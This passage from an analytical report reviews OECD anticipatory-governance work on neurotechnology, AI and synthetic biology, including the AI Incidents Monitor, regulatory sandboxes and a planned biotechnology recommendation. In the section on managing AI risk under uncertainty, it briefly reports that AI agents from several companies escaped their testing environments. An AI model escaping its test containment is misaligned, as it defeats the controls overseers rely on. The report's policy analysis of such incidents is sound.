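The other examples under the public-good goal are weaker evidence of the Recommendation's influence. Three of them predate it: a Norwegian–American science prize from 2005, the ethics work of the EU's Human Brain Project from 2013, and an Irish innovation prize from 2018. They are useful models for policymakers, but the number of examples in the toolkit is a poor measure of the Recommendation's effect.

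### Uptake

The Council had told the CSTP to report on implementation by 11 December 2024. The OECD carried out a reporting exercise that year, and Kreiling described the results briefly at the April 2026 meeting. She said that countries were implementing the Recommendation mainly through policies rather than new laws, and that discussions of AI had consistently overshadowed neurotechnology.

No public copy of the report can be found. The OECD listed 11 implementation reports that went to its committees or the Council between May 2024 and June 2025, and neurotechnology was not among them. The CSTP may have reported earlier in 2024 or missed the deadline. Kreiling does not say how many countries responded or which policies they had adopted. Her modest assessment is still credible, because she works on implementing the recommendation and had reason to present it favourably.

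It is also consistent with what Science|Business found when the toolkit came out: there were "precious few examples of actual laws" on neurotechnology, and governments had mostly issued guidelines and declarations, with Chile arguably in the lead. A lack of new laws does not in itself mean that countries ignored the Recommendation, which only encourages them to adapt existing laws where appropriate. But a government can issue guidelines without committing money or staff.

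Kreiling thought the recommendation's follow-up lacked practical toolkits and regulatory sandboxes. In her view, countries carry out high-level principles when someone turns them into such tools, as happened with the AI Principles. She may be right, but AI also received far more political attention and money, so it is hard to say how much the toolkits contributed.

Pressure for legislation has since grown. In its 2026 report on a November 2025 workshop, the Council of Europe concluded that existing human rights law leaves no basic gap in standards for neurotechnology. It still called for policy and legislation "as a matter of urgency", because courts act only after somebody has brought a case. Neither the Recommendation nor a charter can take the place of legislation, since a person harmed by a company cannot sue under either.

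### UNESCO's recommendation and the Asilomar meeting

UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, has since produced a broader standard, the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which took effect on 12 November 2025. Infomediu's *Ethics of neurotechnology* (2025), a copy of UNESCO's press release, calls it the "first global normative framework" on the subject, while the OECD calls its own text the first international standard. The two claims are compatible because the OECD's text came six years earlier, but most countries have not adhered to it.

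UNESCO has more than 190 member states, including China. The European Brain Council reported from the April 2026 meeting that more than 70 countries were taking part in UNESCO's assessment of their readiness to govern neurotechnology. That is a quick start, although the assessment does not itself change how a country governs the technology.

UNESCO's text also deals more directly with uses outside the clinic. It warns against intrusive monitoring at work and in schools, and calls for bans on non-therapeutic uses involving children, according to CADE's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology*. It urges governments to pass national rules on mental privacy and commercial misuse. The OECD's principles do not mention children or schools, and mention employment only when calling for protection against discrimination based on brain data. Neither text is legally binding.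 UNESCO's is the more useful starting point for a government worried about consumer headsets, while the OECD's is more useful on research funding, company practice and foresight.

The OECD's recent work has focused on putting ethical principles into practice. In March 2026, people from neuroscience, technology, policy and investment, and people with lived experience, met in California for a conference called Asilomar for the Brain and Mind. The name recalls the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on safety rules for experiments with recombinant DNA. According to the OECD's *Neurotechnology* web page, the 2026 meeting aimed to turn ethical principles into tools for everyday decisions in research, product development, investment and governance. The page lists no tools or commitments that resulted.

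## How the framework is applied to AI and synthetic biology

Ten months after science ministers welcomed the Framework, the OECD published its main attempt to apply it to AI. *Steering AI's Future* (2025) sorts existing AI initiatives, many of them the OECD's own, under the Framework's five elements, which came from Winickoff's programme. Karine Perset, Luis Aranda and Bénédicte Rispal, of the OECD's AI staff, wrote the paper for the Working Party on AI Governance, and the Digital Policy Committee approved it in December 2024. Winickoff and Kreiling commented on the text and co-ordinated the wider project behind it, which brought several OECD committees together to work on technology governance.

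### The five elements in AI policy

Perset and colleagues put the OECD's AI Principles under guiding values. The Principles consist of five values for people who develop or use AI and five recommendations to governments. Perset and colleagues reported that the European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations use the OECD's definition of an AI system in their rules or guidance. This is good evidence that the AI Recommendation has been influential, but not that the Framework has, because the Recommendation came first. Governments can also share a definition while disagreeing about what to regulate.

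To help developers apply the Principles, the OECD runs an online catalogue of tools for problems such as bias or a lack of transparency. Developers can submit tools and describe their experience of using them. Perset and colleagues acknowledged that such tools are hard to find and that knowing which work best is even harder. User reports may help a little with that, but they can't replace tests that compare the tools directly.

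The main example of strategic intelligence is the AI Incidents Monitor, which the OECD launched in November 2023. Machine-learning models search the international news for AI incidents, in which an AI system has caused harm, and hazards, in which one could. The software classifies the reports so that policymakers can see which kinds of harm are becoming more common. The OECD also uses the monitor to look for weak signals of future threats. Perset and colleagues illustrated this with an entry headed "How gun-toting robot dogs could become weapons of mass destruction". A person still has to judge whether such an entry is an early warning or just an attention-grabbing headline.

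The monitor relied entirely on media reports when the paper came out, so its data were probably incomplete and possibly unrepresentative, as Perset and colleagues admitted. If journalists become more interested in AI, the number of recorded incidents will rise even if AI does no more harm. Accidents that companies keep secret won't appear. The OECD planned to add court rulings, decisions by oversight bodies and reports submitted by outsiders.

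An OECD expert group on AI futures has studied the longer-term future of AI since July 2023. It collected 21 possible benefits, 38 risks and 66 policy responses from a literature review, expert discussions and public input, then chose ten of each as priorities. The priority risks include problems of frontier AI (the most capable models), such as companies racing to release AI without investing enough in safety, and inadequate methods of aligning AI with human values. The group's suggested responses, which are not binding, include clearer liability rules, limits on certain "red line" uses and measures to slow the race.

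Perset and colleagues classified stakeholder engagement by how much influence it gives people. The OECD informs people through a blog and a LinkedIn community of more than 30,000 members, and it has consulted the public on questions such as how to classify AI systems. It collaborates most closely with the working party, whose members are mostly national officials, and a network of over 400 experts from government, business, universities, trade unions and civil society. Ordinary citizens can comment, but neither of these groups gives them a share in decisions. In 2018 Winickoff and Pfotenhauer wanted the public to help decide what research was for, which would give people far more influence than following the OECD on LinkedIn.

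Regulatory sandboxes are the main tool under agile regulation. A company whose AI product doesn't fit the existing rules can apply to join one. The regulator chooses the participants and may exempt them from particular legal requirements, typically for about six months. The company tries out the product while the regulator gives it legal advice. The regulator then uses the technical and market data from the trial to decide whether the law needs to change.

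Norway's data protection authority opened a sandbox in 2020 for AI projects that use personal data. Singapore developed one for generative AI in 2023, and Spain set one up to help companies prepare for the EU's AI Act. But regulators may lack the expertise to run a sandbox well, many sandboxes have room for only a few firms, and consumers can suffer if the safeguards fail. A company has already made many of the important design choices by the time it has something to test.

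Business due diligence can start earlier. Under the OECD's guidelines for multinational enterprises, which date from 1976, companies should find out what harm their activities might cause, prevent or reduce it, and account for what they have done. An AI developer following this advice would set internal limits on the systems it wanted to build, consider who might misuse them, design safeguards and talk to representatives of affected communities.

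Under the same guidelines, suppliers, customers and investors should put pressure on a company that causes harm. In 2023 Norway's USD 1.4 trillion wealth fund said it would ask companies in its portfolio to demonstrate accountability and risk management for AI. A fund that large can get companies' attention, though it may find their answers hard to check.

On international co-operation, Perset and colleagues mostly listed existing efforts, including the EU's AI Act, a Council of Europe convention, the G7's voluntary code of conduct and a United Nations advisory body of 39 experts. They wanted these to work together but did not say which should take precedence when they conflict.

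### What the Framework adds to AI policy

Most of these initiatives were under way before April 2024, so they did not originate with the Framework. Perset and colleagues acknowledged this and aimed to map existing work and draw lessons for other fields, such as quantum technology and biotechnology. Like the neurotechnology toolkit, the exercise is partly circular, because the Framework itself drew on the AI Principles.

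Perset and colleagues' map of existing work could have been useful for exposing gaps, but they found something to put under every element. The map includes both a social media page and an expert working party without comparing what they achieve. They also did not apply the Framework's six-dimension diagnosis to AI, though doing so might have helped a government decide what to work on first.

Upstream governance would matter most for decisions to train and release frontier models. Governments could influence early neurotechnology research because they paid for much of it. Private companies pay for most frontier models, so governments have much less of this influence over them. Due diligence is the nearest substitute, since a company that took it seriously would set limits on a model before building it. However, the company would choose those limits itself and would not need outside approval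 to train or sell the model.

The OECD also runs a reporting framework for the G7 code, through which developers of advanced AI can report how they manage risks. *Governing agentic AI*, a late-2026 post on the OECD.AI site, covers early findings on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. According to *How anticipatory governance can lead to AI policies*, a post on the 2025 paper, the framework could help regulators learn from companies' practical experience. That would be valuable, because companies know much more than governments about what happens during development. But reporting is voluntary, and companies that report still make their own decisions about release.

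*How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) is about what governments can do when they cannot estimate a risk at all. It appeared on the OECD.AI blog on 4 December, with a disclaimer that the opinions are the authors' own and not necessarily the OECD's. It is not the work of Winickoff's programme.

Ordinary risk assessment starts by estimating how likely an event is and how much damage it would do. Régis and her co-authors argued that, for many AI risks, neither estimate is reliable. There is little historical evidence, the models change quickly, and a model's behaviour in tests doesn't always predict its behaviour in use. For example, policymakers may know that AI can help with certain cyberattacks without knowing how much more frequent or severe attacks will become. If they wait for conclusive data, it may arrive too late to prevent the harm.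 This is close to the Collingridge dilemma, except that AI is already in wide use. In OECD countries, 20.2% of firms had adopted it by 2025, up from 8.7% in 2023.

The post draws on a guide for policymakers that three researchers wrote with support from Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. They proposed making society more resilient by reducing its vulnerabilities, stopping harm from spreading and keeping the capacity to adapt. For example, a hospital that can keep treating patients when its computers fail is safer whatever the next AI model can do. Resilience is a useful addition to the Framework because it doesn't depend on developers' co-operation. But it moves much of the work from the companies that create a risk to the people exposed to it, and some harms may be too large to absorb.

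Régis and her co-authors wrote after AI agents from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had escaped their testing environments. They linked to an entry in the OECD's incidents monitor, so the monitor had recorded a problem that arose during testing, at least once the press had reported it. A sandbox for products nearing the market would not have covered such a problem.

### Synthetic biology

Governments can influence synthetic biology more directly because they finance much of it. In a November 2025 brief on biotechnology, the OECD described direct funding, public–private partnerships and incentives to buy bio-based products, with examples from the European Union and the United States. A government can attach conditions to this support before there is any product to regulate.

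In February 2025, the OECD published *Synthetic biology in focus*, a paper on the field's policy issues. In a 2025 analysis that the OECD later summarised, Robinson and his colleague Nadal saw the greatest potential in areas such as personalised therapies, bio-based materials and the use of AI to design biological systems. They also warned that engineered organisms could have unintended effects on ecosystems, that wider access to DNA synthesis could make misuse easier, and that weak regulation in one country could put others at risk.

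In May 2026 Sarliève and García used the Framework to examine what OECD countries were doing about all this. They compared five kinds of policy instrument:

- national strategies and roadmaps
- funding and investment
- regulation
- public consultations and forums for different interest groups
- advisory and expert bodies

They looked at how countries use these instruments to put each element of the Framework into practice. They mainly argued that governments already have plenty of policies and that OECD members need to make them work together. For instance, a national strategy's promise of safe and equitable biotechnology means little if the research funder leaves safety and equity out of its grant criteria.

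Sarliève and García found governments stating their values more explicitly, doing more foresight, involving more people, experimenting with regulation and co-operating across borders. These five trends match the Framework's five elements exactly, but this is unsurprising because the two researchers used those elements to decide where to look. They described the trends as consistent with the Framework but did not show that the Framework caused them.

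According to the paper's summary, implementation "remains uneven". Many countries mention responsible innovation in their strategies but have not fully built it into their policies. Foresight work is fragmented, governments often consult people only occasionally, and regulators still struggle with products that fall under several sets of rules or none. This assessment deserves some weight because the OECD had good reason to present its own Framework as a success.

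South Korea has gone furthest towards combining in one law several instruments that other countries handle separately. In April 2025 it passed a Synthetic Biology Promotion Act, which the government says is the first of its kind in the world. According to Asia Economy's *Korea to Lead Global Discussions on Synthetic Biology Norms* (2025), the act supports research, international co-operation and biofoundries, which are facilities that automate the design and production of organisms. It also provides a legal basis for safety management and responsible research.

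The science ministry set out the details later, in a draft decree published on 23 February 2026. It allowed 40 days for public comment and planned to finish the decree before the act took effect on 23 April, according to MLex's *South Korea issues draft enforcement decree for AI-linked synthetic biology law* (2026). That left less than three weeks to deal with the comments, which was enough time to correct mistakes but hardly enough to rethink the rules. Parliament had already settled the law's general direction.

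The United Kingdom offers a smaller example of experimental regulation. According to EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce in New York, the UK's Engineering Biology Sandbox Fund gave the Food Standards Agency £1.6 million in 2024 for a sandbox on cell-cultivated products, which are foods grown from animal cells. Much of the benefit goes to the regulator, whose staff can learn about an unfamiliar kind of food before they have to rule on many applications.

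### AI combined with biology

Sarliève and García argued that AI and laboratory automation are speeding up discovery in biology, which makes slow, static regulation harder to defend. Combining AI with biology also creates its own problems, because regulators of one field often know little about the other.

The OECD examined the combination more closely in an earlier paper, *Synthetic biology, AI and automation* (November 2025). The paper is a technology assessment, one of the Framework's tools for strategic intelligence. In it, the OECD described cases in which language models and robotics are being combined with synthetic biology, considered how each might develop, and gave policy options for problems such as biosecurity, data supply and human oversight. Bergeson and Hutton (2026), in *OECD Will Hold Webinar on Policy Paper on Synthetic Biology*, reported that the OECD planned to present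 the work publicly in May 2026.

This demonstrates the Framework better than the mapping of AI policy does, because the OECD used one of the Framework's methods to study an emerging combination of technologies and produced options that governments could act on. It does not show whether any government has acted on them.

### The planned biotechnology Recommendation

The OECD's *Synthetic biology: a game changer for economic sustainability, security and resilience* announced in February 2025 that the organisation would develop a Recommendation on responsible innovation in synthetic biology, which would turn some of this analysis into political commitments. Korea hosted a workshop on the draft in Incheon on 25 and 26 September 2025, with officials from countries including the United Kingdom, Sweden and Australia. Participants shared national experiences on the first day and discussed the draft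 in private on the second. Governments often negotiate in private, but doing so is somewhat at odds with the programme's recommendation to engage the public early.

The OECD does not appear to have published a draft. The best guide to its contents is an interview Winickoff gave at the time, published by Asia Economy as *OECD to Include Biosecurity and Data Access in Recommendations*. He said the text would cover biosecurity, including the principle that nobody should turn biological materials into weapons. It would also cover cross-border access to the data that AI and synthetic biology generate together, technology exchanges between biofoundries, and public goals such as ending hunger and disease.

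Some of these aims conflict. Sharing data and equipment helps poorer countries and speeds up research, but it may also help someone who wants to make a pathogen more dangerous. The neurotechnology Recommendation left readers to resolve such conflicts. That omission would be more serious in biosecurity, because a single misuse could harm people in many countries.

Winickoff expected the OECD to announce the Recommendation in April 2026. By May the OECD had broadened its subject to emerging biotechnologies and postponed it to the end of the year. By early December there was no public sign that it had been adopted. In late November, the OECD's web page on anticipatory governance, which promotes several of the programme's other products, did not mention an adopted text. The delay is modest compared with the five years the neurotechnology Recommendation took. The broader subject should keep the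 text useful for longer if it doesn't make the principles too vague.

### TArGET Health

The OECD and the World Health Organization (WHO) have also made a tool for applying the approach to health. The Tool for the Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies in Health (TArGET Health) went online on 10 November 2026. WHO's *Launch of TArGET Health* (2026) explains that governments, researchers and civil society groups often lack the resources and structured process to assess a new technology and choose how to govern it.

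The OECD intends the tool mainly for policymakers, but also for researchers, companies, health services and civil society organisations. Users start with a technology or a health problem, gather the available evidence and bring together people from several disciplines. The tool prompts them to discuss what the technology might do and how it could develop. They should finish with a list of opportunities, risks and possible governance responses.

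WHO says the tool could help governments when they suddenly need to assess something new, want to know whether a technology would solve a problem, want to anticipate future developments, or are planning their strategy. A health ministry considering AI software that interprets brain scans, for example, could bring together doctors, patients, engineers and data protection officials before deciding whether to buy it.

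The WHO tool is more practical than the Framework, which leaves governments to design most of the process. WHO can also reach health ministries in many countries outside the OECD. But a structured discussion still takes time and expertise, which may be scarcest in the ministries that most need help. The tool is too new for there to be any evidence that it has changed a decision.

AI has the longest record of practical use. Legislation borrows the OECD's definition of AI and regulators have run sandboxes, but little of this depends on the Framework. In synthetic biology, the OECD has used the Framework to organise its own research, and national policies that fit its elements may have developed independently. The OECD also reports early uptake of the Framework in the European Commission's research policy. This is stronger evidence than the OECD's use of its own work, and research policy is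 the right place for upstream governance to begin. However, the Commission could adopt the Framework's vocabulary without changing which projects it funds.
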